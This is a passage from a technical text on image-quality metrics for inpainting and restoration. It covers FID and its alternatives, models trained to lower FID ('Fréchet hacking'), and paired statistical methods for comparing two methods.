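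*A Generic Approach for Enhancing GANs by Regularized Latent Optimization* (2021) found that both scores also change with the classifier's regularisation setting, which controls how closely the classifier fits its training images, and therefore reported results for several values. P-IDS figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same number of images and the same regularisation setting.

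### TurboFill and a reference set of five

Xie and colleagues reject FID for inpainting altogether. TurboFill fills a hole according to a text description in four diffusion steps, where most rivals take 50. The researchers computed FID for four methods with two reference sets:

| Method | Five originals | 300 benchmark images |
|---|---|---|
| BrushNet, 50 steps | 29.34 | 90.61 |
| PowerPaint V2, 50 steps | 37.46 | 91.94 |
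| BrushNet, 4 steps | 31.81 | 89.87 |
| TurboFill, 4 steps | 33.15 | 89.83 |

BrushNet with 50 steps has the best FID against one reference set, and TurboFill has the best FID against the other. Xie and colleagues conclude that FID is too sensitive to the choice of reference set to be reliable.

The way they built the image sets undermines that conclusion. The left column compares five filled images with their originals. Five images can vary in at most four of the 2,048 directions that FID measures, so one odd filling could change the order. The right column uses the 300 photographs of DilationBench, the group's own benchmark, as the reference set, apparently with the same five filled images. The scores fit that reading because they are about three times as high as for a typical group of five, whereas comparing 300 filled images with their originals should have given lower scores.

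The right column would then mostly reflect how poorly any five photographs represent 300. All four methods are within 2.1 points of each other, and TurboFill leads by 0.04. The experiment is a good reason not to compute FID on five images, but it provides very little evidence about FID on thousands.

The user study is better evidence for TurboFill. Twenty people viewed 30 groups of images and picked from each the most natural, highest-quality one that fitted the description. TurboFill received more than 70% of the choices against three 50-step methods, where guessing would give 25%. Against four other 4-step methods it received about 64%, where guessing would give 20%. PowerPaint V2 lost this vote even though it had the best no-reference scores in the masked region. Xie and colleagues show that some of its sharp, colourful fillings contain gross mistakes, such as a tiger with two heads.

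### Artifact area

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues designed a measure for inpainting that needs neither an original nor a large set of images. They trained a network on the professionals' markings to outline visible flaws, and defined the Perceptual Artifact Ratio, or PAR, as

PAR = area of the flaws inside the hole / area of the hole

PAR counts only the hole, so known pixels can't dilute the score. In the object-removal test at the start of this section, it matched 72.9% of people's clear preferences. Its advantage over MUSIQ came almost entirely from two of the four pairs of methods. On the other two pairs, PAR and MUSIQ were within a point of each other.

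PAR relies on human markings, and people disagree about where a flaw begins and ends. When three more people with a background in photography or design marked 479 test images, the area marked by both a given person and the original team was only 37% to 46% of the area marked by either. The network reached 47%, so it agrees with the team about as well as another person does. PAR also measures the area of flaws, not their severity. A misplaced eye may spoil a face but add little to PAR because it covers few pixels. The network was trained on images from three methods from 2020 and 2021, whose flaws included broken lines and blobs of colour, and it may not recognise a different kind of flaw, such as a cleanly drawn second head.

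Lowering PAR doesn't always produce a visible improvement. The researchers had LaMa refill the flawed areas repeatedly, and by the fifth filling the average PAR had fallen from 0.38 to 0.12. People who compared the first and fifth fillings of 500 images preferred the fifth for 30% of them and saw no difference in 68%.

### Self-consistency

Chen, Zhang and colleagues' measure tests whether a filling makes sense together with the rest of the picture:

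1. Fill the hole with the method under test.
2. Hide small scattered patches of the result, but only in the area that was known from the start.
3. Have a second inpainting network fill these patches.
4. Measure the LPIPS distance between the pictures from steps 1 and 3, and average it over ten sets of patches.

A coherent picture should give the second network useful context, while a strange filling should mislead it. The scattered patches are small enough that the surrounding pixels largely determine their content, so LPIPS is more reliable for them than for a large hole.

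The ranking of inpainting methods depends on the measure. On masks covering 40–60% of the picture, LaMa has the lowest LPIPS distance from the original (0.235, against 0.264 for Stable Diffusion). On self-consistency, Stable Diffusion is best at 0.209, and LaMa is third of five at 0.242. But Stable Diffusion was also the second network in the self-consistency test, and it may be better at continuing its own style than that of other methods. Hiding only the originally known area reduces any such advantage but doesn't remove it, because the second network still uses the first filling as context.

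The researchers report that the measure agrees with human judgement. Hole size still distorts it, this time in the opposite direction. When patches cover 40% of the known area, step 2 hides 36% of a picture with a 10% hole but only 20% of one with a 50% hole. So LaMa's score improves from 0.282 on the smallest masks to 0.242 on the largest, although larger holes are harder to fill.

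## Models trained to lower FID

When LaMa repeatedly refilled its flawed areas, the measured area of artifacts fell by two thirds, but people usually saw no difference. Training a model to lower FID can likewise improve the score without a visible improvement in the images. This was a minor concern for years because researchers could compare finished models by FID but had no practical way to train on it. In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues made such training work for models that generate new images (*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*), and by November another group had adapted it to restoration.

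### How FD-loss works

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. At each step, the computer works out how a small change in each of the network's settings would change the loss (the gradient), then adjusts the settings to lower it. FID is a smooth formula, so it has a gradient and can be used as the loss. But a reliable estimate of its covariance matrix needs tens of thousands of images, and computing gradients is practical for only a small batch at each step. When Yang and colleagues estimated the covariance from a batch of 1,024 images alone, the generator's FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

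Their method, FD-loss, estimates the mean and covariance from many recent images but computes gradients only through the current batch, treating everything older as fixed. One version keeps a queue of features. Each step adds the features of the new batch, drops the oldest 1,024 and computes the Fréchet distance over the whole queue. The other version stores only running averages of the features and of their products, and updates them like this:

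new average = β · old average + (1 − β) · batch average

Suppose a single feature has a running mean of 4 and a running mean square of 17, so its variance is 17 − 4² = 1. The next batch has a mean of 6 and a mean square of 37. If β is 0.9, the running mean becomes 4.2 and the running mean square becomes 19, so the variance is 19 − 4.2² = 1.36. Yang and colleagues set β to 0.999, so each batch moves the running averages only a thousandth of the way toward its own values.

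They tested these choices on the smallest version of pMF, a generator that produces an image in a single pass through the network. A queue of 5,000 images lowered its FID to 1.05, and a queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89. With 500,000 it was 1.22, because many of the stored features came from an outdated state of the generator. Running averages gave the lowest FID, 0.81. In every case, training started from a generator that was already trained and needed real photographs only once, to compute their mean and covariance.

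### A better FID than real photographs

The largest version of pMF went from an FID of 2.29 to 0.72 on ImageNet, measured against ImageNet's training photographs. Against the same reference set, 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68. Finite-sample bias does not obviously explain why the model scores lower than real photographs, because both scores use 50,000 images.

Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of three-by-three image grids, both of the same category of object, and asked which had the higher visual fidelity. Over 2,929 votes, people still preferred real photographs to even the strongest generator in the test. They also preferred the FD-loss models to the generators they were trained from, so the training improved the pictures. These FD-loss models had trained on the features of three networks, however, and the vote did not include the model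 with an FID of 0.72, which had trained on Inception features alone.

### Dividing by the score of real photographs

Yang and colleagues propose a replacement score that uses real photographs as the yardstick. For any feature network, it is

FDr = distance from generated images to training photographs / distance from validation photographs to training photographs

where both distances use the Fréchet formula. Validation photographs score exactly 1. The final score, FDr⁶, is the average of this ratio over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. ConvNeXt is a more modern recognition network. DINOv2 and MAE learned from photographs without labels, MAE by filling in hidden parts of them. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned to match pictures with text.

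After training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, the largest pMF generates images at a distance of 24.69 from the training photographs, measured with DINOv2 features. The validation photographs are at a distance of 14.19, so the ratio is 24.69 / 14.19 = 1.74. The ratio is 0.46 with Inception features, 0.57 with ConvNeXt, 0.35 with MAE, 2.46 with SigLIP and 5.77 with CLIP, and the average of all six is 1.89. The version with the record FID of 0.72 has an average of 4.86.

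The Fréchet formula gives a squared distance, so a ratio of 1.74 means about 1.3 times as far from the training set. Yang and colleagues instead interpret a ratio of 2 as twice as far. When the ratios are averaged, a very low ratio on a network used in training can also offset a high one on another network. In this example, CLIP alone contributes half of the total.

The researchers say that the score depends on which networks it uses and still compares only means and covariances. They believe that some visible flaws are missed by every network they tried, and they do not offer the score as a replacement for human evaluation.

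### Better pictures with a worse FID

To test whether the lowest FID goes with the best pictures, Yang and colleagues trained copies of the smallest pMF on different features. The table gives FID, the ratios for four of the networks, and the average over all six:

| Features used in training | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
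| Inception | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 10.84 | 5.85 |

Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP made FID worse than it was for the starting model, but improved FDr⁶ more than training on Inception did. Yang and colleagues report that the three resulting models also generate objects with better structure than the Inception-trained model does.

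That judgement comes from their own comparison of samples, and the human vote did not include these models. The averages in the last column also make the difference look clearer than it is, because each includes the network that the model trained on. Neither the Inception-trained nor the SigLIP-trained model used any of the four networks in the middle columns. Over those four, the Inception-trained model averages 9.59 and the SigLIP-trained model 6.72, but the SigLIP-trained model is better only on DINOv2 and CLIP. It is slightly worse on MAE and much worse on ConvNeXt.

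A deliberate stress test is more convincing. The researchers trained the same generator on Inception-based scores with steps 100 times as large as usual. Its FID still improved, from 3.31 to 2.09, but the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

### Fréchet hacking and AdvFD

In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues call this problem Fréchet hacking and demonstrate it in two ways. First, without changing the small pMF generator, they searched for one noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The noise they found is plainly visible, yet it reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Second, they tracked JiT, a diffusion model, while it trained on Inception features to produce images in one step. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio got 8.5% worse.

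Scores on held-out networks, those not used in training, often improve too, but more slowly. In Yang and colleagues' results for the largest pMF, training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE reduced the average ratio for those three networks from 7.65 to 1.09, a fall of 86%. The average for the three held-out networks fell from 6.09 to 2.69, or 56%. Most of the gain therefore carried over, but measuring only with the networks used in training would have overestimated it.

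Gao and colleagues' remedy is to add a feature network that keeps learning. Training alternates between two updates:

1. The generator changes to reduce the Fréchet distance, both in the fixed networks and in the learning one.
2. The learning network changes to increase the distance between real and generated images, so that it picks up differences that remain.

This resembles the contest between the two networks in a GAN. The learning network could double all its features, which would quadruple the distance without revealing any new difference. To prevent this, the researchers rescale the features so that those of real images have a mean of about zero, a variance of about one in every direction and almost no covariance. Without this step, FID rose to 10.69.

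In the table, the held-out score is the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP:

| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | Held-out, FD-loss | Held-out, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT, small | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT, medium | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT, large | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF, large | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

AdvFD improves the held-out score every time, by a lot for JiT and only slightly for pMF. It also takes longer to train, so the researchers gave FD-loss the same computing time on the small JiT. The held-out score barely changed, to 8.63, but FID worsened from 1.00 to 1.71. Because the longer run worsened the metric it was trained to lower, it is a poor baseline and not an example of hacking. The evidence for AdvFD consists of these ratios and example pictures, so it still needs a test with human raters.

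### Matching ImageNet classes

FID was open to this kind of manipulation long before anyone trained on it at scale. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) traced the problem to Inception's training as an ImageNet classifier. One simple calculation converts its 2,048 features into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, none of which is a person or a face. The researchers found that the parts of generated portraits that affected FID most were usually outside the face, around things like seat belts and bow ties.

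They then lowered FID without changing the generator at all. They started with StyleGAN2 faces and chose which ones to keep, so that Inception's top category occurred as often among the generated faces as among the real ones. This alone reduced FID from 5.30 to 4.70. Next they generated 250,000 faces, gave each a weight, adjusted the weights to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 faces according to the weights. They scored this selection with several measures:

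| Measure | Random faces | Selected faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| KID × 1,000 | 1.52 | 0.19 | −87.5% |
| Fréchet distance, ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| Fréchet distance, CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The researchers could see no clear improvement in the pictures. Flawed images were about as common among faces with high weights as among those with low weights. Although the selection used only Inception, the score from ResNet-50, another network trained to recognise ImageNet categories, improved much more than the score from CLIP. KID improved even more than FID, and because it uses the same features, reporting it as well gives no protection here.

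A model can get this advantage by accident. Projected FastGAN trains against a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that its faces were more distorted than StyleGAN2's at a similar FID, and that StyleGAN2 had a lower Fréchet distance when they used CLIP features. They advise checking any improvement in FID with a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

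### Human ratings, DINOv2 and CMMD

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with human judgement on a much larger scale. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models, covering four image collections. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether individual images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers in total. The researchers considered a model more realistic the more often participants were wrong about its images.

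On the three collections of larger images, no common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with these error rates. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four collections, but GANs often had the better FID. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 removed most of the disagreement with human judgments. Changing the formula made little difference, since the Fréchet distance, its bias-corrected version and the distance used in KID ranked the models almost identically when they used the same features.

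Differences in variety within each ImageNet category did not explain the mismatch between FID and human judgments. Stein and colleagues measured this variety because FID rewards it, whereas people had judged only realism. GigaGAN, for instance, was further from the variety of real photographs than most diffusion models, yet it had a better FID.

These results make DINOv2 a good choice for evaluating models that were not trained on it, but it can still be hacked. When Yang and colleagues trained on DINOv2 features, the DINOv2 ratio fell by 79% and the MAE ratio by only 21%.

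CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, differs from FID in both its features and its formula. Its features come from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images according to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025). Like KID, CMMD has no finite-sample bias, but it uses a different measure of similarity, which is 1 for two images with identical features and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as the features move apart. According to *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on medical images, Jayasumana and colleagues found cases in which FID disagreed with human raters, failed to reflect gradual improvements or improved when they distorted the images, whereas CMMD behaved consistently. *M3-Score* also cautions that CLIP was trained on natural images, so CMMD may be less suitable for medical scans.

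The Inception features probably matter more than the bell curve. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also computed a bell-curve version of KID on these features, and their selection of faces lowered it by 88%.

### A Fréchet loss for restoration

Unmodified FD-loss suits restoration badly because it ignores which restored image belongs to which original. *An Efficient Training Paradigm for Image Restoration via Improved Fréchet Loss* addresses this by mixing the features of each restored image and its original into the running averages for their respective sets, so that training pulls each restored image towards its own original. Deliberately mismatching the originals within each batch visibly changed the subjects of the restored images. The paper also computes the distance on features from small patches, since restoration errors are often local.

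The full loss is the sum of squared pixel error, LPIPS, and the Fréchet distance in the features of SigLIP, MAE and the no-reference score MANIQA. The model restores a picture in one step and took about 60 GPU-hours to train.

For the user study, 24 people each chose the best of four results for 20 real damaged photographs, considering both quality and consistency with the input. The other scores in the table come from DIV2K photographs with artificial damage:

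| Method | PSNR | LPIPS | DISTS | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 19.41 | 0.316 | 0.149 | 74.1 | 0.750 | 40.6% |
| HYPIR | 19.04 | 0.324 | 0.145 | 71.4 | 0.692 | 29.6% |
| OMGSR | 20.08 | 0.298 | 0.146 | 71.4 | 0.623 | 20.4% |
| ODTSR | 20.41 | 0.335 | 0.146 | 70.9 | 0.608 | 9.4% |

The percentages correspond to about 195 choices for the new method and 142 for HYPIR, out of 480. The lead is clear, but the study used only 20 photographs and the researchers were testing their own method. OMGSR has the best LPIPS but came third in the vote, and ODTSR has the best PSNR but came last. This is only weak evidence against LPIPS and PSNR, because the scores and the votes come from different photographs.

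The no-reference scores and the participants in the user study both ranked the new method first, but the scores are not fully independent of the method's training. The method was trained on MANIQA's features, so the researchers sensibly left MANIQA out of their results. They kept MUSIQ, a closely related metric that was also trained on human ratings. Part of the method's lead on MUSIQ could therefore come from its training, so the user study is better evidence.

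The researchers also trained versions with simpler losses. The version trained with only pixel error and LPIPS produced textures that were too smooth, and its MUSIQ score was 68.7 on a set of real photographs. Adding the squared difference between the features of each result and those of its original, taken from the same three networks, raised the score to 71.7, but the textures looked unnatural. Replacing that squared difference with the Fréchet distance raised the score to 74.8, and the detail looked more coherent. This fits the perception-distortion trade-off, because the Fréchet distance penalises the averaged results that the simpler losses favour.

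The paper acknowledges that its loss still uses only means and covariances, and that the fixed networks may miss some of what matters in a restored picture.

### What a score shows after training on it

When a model trained to lower FID does well on it, the training worked. If the test images are new, the gain also extends beyond the training images. A good score doesn't show that people would see an improvement, since the visible noise in Gao and colleagues' experiment also lowered FID. A poor score is more informative, because the model was trained to improve it.

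If only one of two models was trained to lower FID, comparing them by FID is unfair to the other. The trained model also has an advantage on related measures that use other networks, though the advantage seems to shrink as those networks have less in common with Inception. After the small pMF was trained with Inception, its ratio fell by 35% when measured with ConvNeXt, which, like Inception, was trained on ImageNet labels, but by only 10% with CLIP.

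The same applies to LPIPS, which restoration researchers often use as a loss because it needs only one pair of images at a time. Training on the VGG version and testing with the AlexNet version is a weak check, since both networks learned to recognise ImageNet categories. FID may not be an independent check either, because its Inception network learned the same categories, though none of these experiments tested this. DINOv2 or CLIP features are a safer check for a model trained on LPIPS, and human ratings are safer still.

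A model's LPIPS score can still be informative when the model was trained on LPIPS. The new restoration method had LPIPS in its loss, yet it only tied for fourth among 12 methods on that measure. Since training didn't neglect LPIPS, it is more likely that the Fréchet part of the loss led the model to produce realistic detail that differs from the originals, which would also explain its low PSNR.

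## Comparing two methods on the same corrupted images

Two methods can score differently because they were tested on different images. If one group tests its method on plain portraits and another tests a rival on crowded streets, the first group will probably report better scores whichever method is better. The test images are then a confounder. In a paired comparison, both methods restore the same corrupted images, and researchers compare the scores image by image. This removes the confounder and makes small differences between the methods much easier to detect.

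### An invented test

In a hypothetical test, two inpainting methods, A and B, restore the same 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, both methods receive the same mask and added noise. A averages an LPIPS of 0.150 and B averages 0.146, so B is better by 0.004.

If the inputs had differed, any of these could have caused a gap of that size:

- Images: A hole in a clear sky is easier to fill than one in a crowd, so a few more skies in B's test set would lower its average.
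- Masks: If a method copies the known pixels, LPIPS rises roughly in proportion to the area of the hole. If A's holes covered 26% of the picture on average and B's covered 25%, A's LPIPS would be about 4% higher, which is 0.006.
- Noise: When Luo and Huang tested inpainting on faces, their method PPS had an LPIPS of 0.111 with a noise level of 0.05 and 0.176 with a noise level of 0.15. If LPIPS rises evenly in between, going from 0.05 to 0.06 would add about 0.006.

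Saving the corrupted images and masks once and giving both methods the same files is safer than setting the same seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Many groups rely on the seed to keep the inputs the same, but two programs that use random numbers in a different order will produce different masks and noise from it.

### The standard error with and without pairing

Even with identical inputs, B's lead could be due to chance, because another 1,000 photographs would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much an average typically varies from one such set of photographs to another. It is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of the number of values.

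Four images are enough to show why pairing helps:

| Image | LPIPS, A | LPIPS, B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13 across images because some images are much harder than others. But an image that is hard for A is also hard for B, so the differences between their scores on the same image have a standard deviation of only 0.008.

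The general formula for the variance of the differences is

variance of (a − b) = s_A² + s_B² − 2 · r · s_A · s_B

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores and r is the correlation between them. Suppose that in the invented test both standard deviations are 0.08 and the correlation is 0.9. The variance is then 0.0064 + 0.0064 − 0.01152 = 0.00128, and its square root is about 0.036. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.0011.

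If A and B had restored separate sets of 1,000 photographs, the correlation would be zero and the last term would disappear, leaving a variance of 0.0128 and a standard error of 0.0036. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated tests.

| | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | 95% confidence interval |
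|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 0.0011 | 3.5 | 0.0018 to 0.0062 |
| Unpaired | 0.0036 | 1.1 | −0.0030 to 0.0110 |

The paired test gives good evidence that B has the lower LPIPS on photographs like these. The unpaired test does not show which method is better, although both tests compare the same two averages.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formulas for comparing language models on a list of questions. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 removes 90% of it, so an unpaired test would need 10,000 images per method to be as precise. A correlation of 0.5 removes half. (Miller's worked example gives a third for this case, which seems to be a slip, since his own formula gives a half.)

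Researchers get this benefit only if they calculate the standard error from the differences. Each method's average and standard deviation aren't enough to calculate it, even if both methods restored the same images. Miller therefore recommends publishing the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation.

The same formula gives the number of images a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. With the invented figures, that means about 100 images to detect a difference of 0.010 and about 2,500 to detect a difference of 0.002.

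All of this assumes that the images are independent, which frames from one video or crops of one photograph are not. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that treats every question as independent. For language models, the software library *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing and groups of related items. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

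### Wins and mask sizes

An average difference of 0.004 could mean that B is slightly better on most images, or that the methods tie on 950 images and B is better by 0.08 on the other 50. The share of images on which B has the lower LPIPS helps to tell these cases apart. If B wins on 540 of the 1,000 images, that share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 50.9% to 57.1%. B's advantage is then probably real, but B has only about a 54% chance of scoring better on any single photograph.

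Splitting the result by mask size can show more. These figures are also invented, and they average to the same 0.004:

| Area of the hole | Images | A minus B | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 400 | −0.001 | −0.003 to 0.001 |
| 20–40% | 400 | 0.004 | 0.001 to 0.007 |
| 40–60% | 200 | 0.014 | 0.006 to 0.022 |

Images with the largest holes make up a fifth of the test set but account for 70% of the overall difference. Someone who only needs to remove scratches would have no reason to prefer B. Researchers should choose the size groups before they see the results, because if they try enough ways of dividing the images, either method will come out ahead in some group by chance.

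### A swap test for FID

None of these calculations works for FID, because a single image has no FID of its own. An image's effect on the set's FID depends on the other images in the set. For example, adding an image with a high value on some feature makes FID worse if the results already average too high on that feature, but improves it if they average too low.

Pairing can still help, through a test that randomly swaps the two methods' outputs:

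1. Compute the FID of A's results and of B's results against the same reference set, and note the difference.
2. Toss a coin for each of the 1,000 photographs. On heads, move A's output to B's set and B's output to A's set.
3. Compute the FID of the two mixed sets and note the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Count how often a random swap gave a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

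If it made no difference which method had produced which output, the real difference would look like a typical result of the random swaps. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of swaps with a difference at least as large) / (1 + number of swaps)

Suppose A has an FID of 20.0 and B has 18.5, and 299 of 9,999 random swaps give a difference of at least 1.5. The p-value is then (299 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.03. The added 1s count the real arrangement among the possibilities, so p can never be zero.

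*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test, with 10,000 rounds of swapping, to compare two ways of prompting a model. The test is simpler for LPIPS because swapping an image's two outputs only changes the sign of their LPIPS difference. *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events* (2025) applies the sign-flipping version to scores for individual people.

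Every mixed set contains one output for each photograph, so the number of images and their subjects stay the same. A program can store the Inception features and reuse them, so the image networks don't have to run again. The matrix calculations still take time, and *Medical diffusion on a budget* (2023) gave that as its reason for not running a permutation test, the type of test that includes swap tests.

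A small p-value shows that the gap in measured FID is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the gap would remain with more images. If A's finite-sample bias at 1,000 images is one point larger than B's, the swap test can correctly detect a gap that would disappear with unlimited images. It can also detect a difference unrelated to quality, for example if only A's results were saved as JPEG files.

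### Why resampling with replacement distorts FID

The bootstrap is a more common way to put an error bar on FID. It draws 1,000 results at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 available, computes FID on the draw, and repeats this many times. The spread of these FID values estimates how much FID would vary between real tests.

The chance that a given image never appears in a draw is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.368. A draw therefore contains about 632 different images on average, and the rest are duplicates. Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016), in *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items*, worked out how this number varies. The duplicates are not a problem for averages such as LPIPS, but FID has a bias that grows as the sample shrinks.

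Some of the 632 distinct images in a bootstrap draw count two or three times, so in the K/N formula the draw behaves like only about 500 independent images, and the bias doubles. In the earlier example of two methods with different values of K, the better method scored 30 on 1,000 images and the worse one scored 28. Their bootstrap draws would average about 40 and 34, so the worse method's false lead would grow from 2 points to 6.

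*Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026) reports an FID of 5.86 for its own model on 50,000 generated bedrooms, but the 95% bootstrap interval, 6.03 to 6.22, lies entirely above that score. The paper correctly attributes this shift to the smaller number of distinct images in each bootstrap sample. The rival model's FID shifted by almost the same amount, from 6.21 to an average of 6.48, so the ranking didn't change. If the shift is proportional to 1/N, it would be about 14 points for the same models with 1,000 images, and a small difference in K could then matter a great deal.

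*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tries to correct for this by using draws of 15,823 images, about 10,000 of them distinct, to match the usual FID on 10,000. By the K/N formula, such a draw behaves like about 7,900 independent images, so the correction is too small.

*ORCA* (2026) reports only the standard deviation of the draws for its 30,000 generated images, which avoids printing a misplaced interval. To compare two methods this way, researchers should draw photograph numbers instead of separate outputs, so that each draw includes both methods' results for the same photographs. If the originals are the reference set, each draw should also include the originals of those photographs. The swap test is still better for deciding whether a gap could be due to chance.

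### Methods that use random numbers

Diffusion methods start from random noise, so one method can fill the same hole differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of test items, from prediction noise, which comes from the random numbers the model uses on each item. Both apply here, and running a method several times on the same images reveals only the prediction noise.

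Averaging the scores from several seeds for each image reduces this second source:

variance of the average = (data variance + prediction variance / number of seeds) / number of images

In the invented test, the differences had a variance of 0.00128. If 0.00048 of that is data variance and 0.00080 is prediction variance, the standard error is 0.00113 with one seed per photograph and 0.00082 with four, and it would still be 0.00069 with unlimited seeds. After a few seeds, adding photographs reduces the standard error more than adding seeds does.

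Four seeds give each method 4,000 results from only 1,000 independent images, so dividing by √4,000 gives a standard error of 0.00057, which is too small. Researchers should first average the four scores for each image and then use the 1,000 averages. Averaging the filled images instead would create a blurred image that the method never produced. Making the sampler less random isn't a fair shortcut, because it changes the method under test. Miller gives the same warning about language models.

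Averaging can greatly increase a paired difference relative to its standard error. When Wang compared two versions of a coding model on 500 programming problems, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem and 3.5 after averaging over five successive training checkpoints.

Two methods can also share seeds, so that both start from the same noise on a given image. *FlowCred* (2026), a video-generation paper, gives the variance of the resulting difference in scores, and its formula has the same form as the one for paired images. Sharing seeds helps only if the same noise tends to move both methods' scores in the same direction. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for economic simulations. In the invented test, if the noise's effects on the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.5, sharing seeds would halve the prediction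 variance and lower the one-seed standard error from 0.00113 to 0.00094.

Sharing noise is most promising for two versions of one diffusion method. It may also work for separately trained diffusion models, since researchers have found that such models turn the same noise into nearly the same image. It would probably do nothing for a GAN and a diffusion model, because they use noise so differently.

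Using the same random seeds for both methods doesn't change the average difference between their scores, but it can change the share of images each method wins. Suppose A's LPIPS on some image is 0.10 with lucky noise and 0.30 with unlucky noise, each half the time, and B's is 0.09 or 0.29. If both methods get lucky or unlucky noise together, B wins every time. With separate noise, B wins 75% of the time, because it loses when only A is lucky. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that sharing randomness can also change how language models rank in head-to-head comparisons. A paper that reports a share of wins should state whether the methods shared seeds.

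Each photograph should have its own seed, because with a single seed all the fillings could share a peculiarity of one noise pattern. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model that used one seed for every multiple-choice question. The answers moved together towards the same letters, and the share of each letter varied about 12 times as much between runs as chance would predict. The number of correct answers did not vary more than expected, so the effect of sharing a seed depends on what is measured.

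A simple way to check the whole procedure is to compare a method with itself, with a different seed for each run. A sound test should give a significant result only about 5% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check of this kind.

Training is also random, and testing both methods on the same images can't remove that variation. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same ImageNet generator 25 times with different seeds and computed FID ten times for each copy. The copies' average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. The standard deviation was 0.44 between copies but only 0.14 between repeated samples from one copy.

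Dufour and colleagues advise treating FID gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive, since that is the standard deviation between separately trained copies of a model. This threshold seems too low. If both methods involve random training, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so a gap measured from one copy of each would have to be about 3.6% to be significant. This concern doesn't arise when both methods use the same pretrained model, as all the methods in Luo and Huang's comparison do.

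### Comparisons by people

User studies can also use pairing. A person sees both methods' results for the same damaged photograph and picks one, so hard photographs affect both methods equally. The software should choose at random which result appears on the left. If undecided people pick the left picture 55% of the time, a method that is always on the left gains votes because of its position.

Delbracio, Talebei and Milanfar (2020), in *Projected Distribution Loss for Image Enhancement*, followed this design. They compared ways of training a restoration network, and for each pair of methods they collected 500 votes on 25 images from online workers, with the order randomised. For a share of votes p, they calculated the standard error as

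√(p(1 − p) / 500)

which is about 0.022 when p is near one half. On very noisy images, their method beat one rival with 57% of the votes, which is 3.2 such errors above an even split.

That formula treats the 500 votes as independent, but each image received about 20 of them. If one method leaves an obvious streak across a face, nearly everyone will vote against it, and the twentieth vote adds little to the first. When every image has m votes, and any two votes on the same image have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

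√(1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With 20 votes per image and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between votes on the same image, the standard error is about 2.2 times larger than if the votes were independent. The 57% result would then be only 1.4 standard errors above an even split. The real correlation might be lower, but if votes on the same image are correlated at all, adding voters can't fully make up for having only 25 images.

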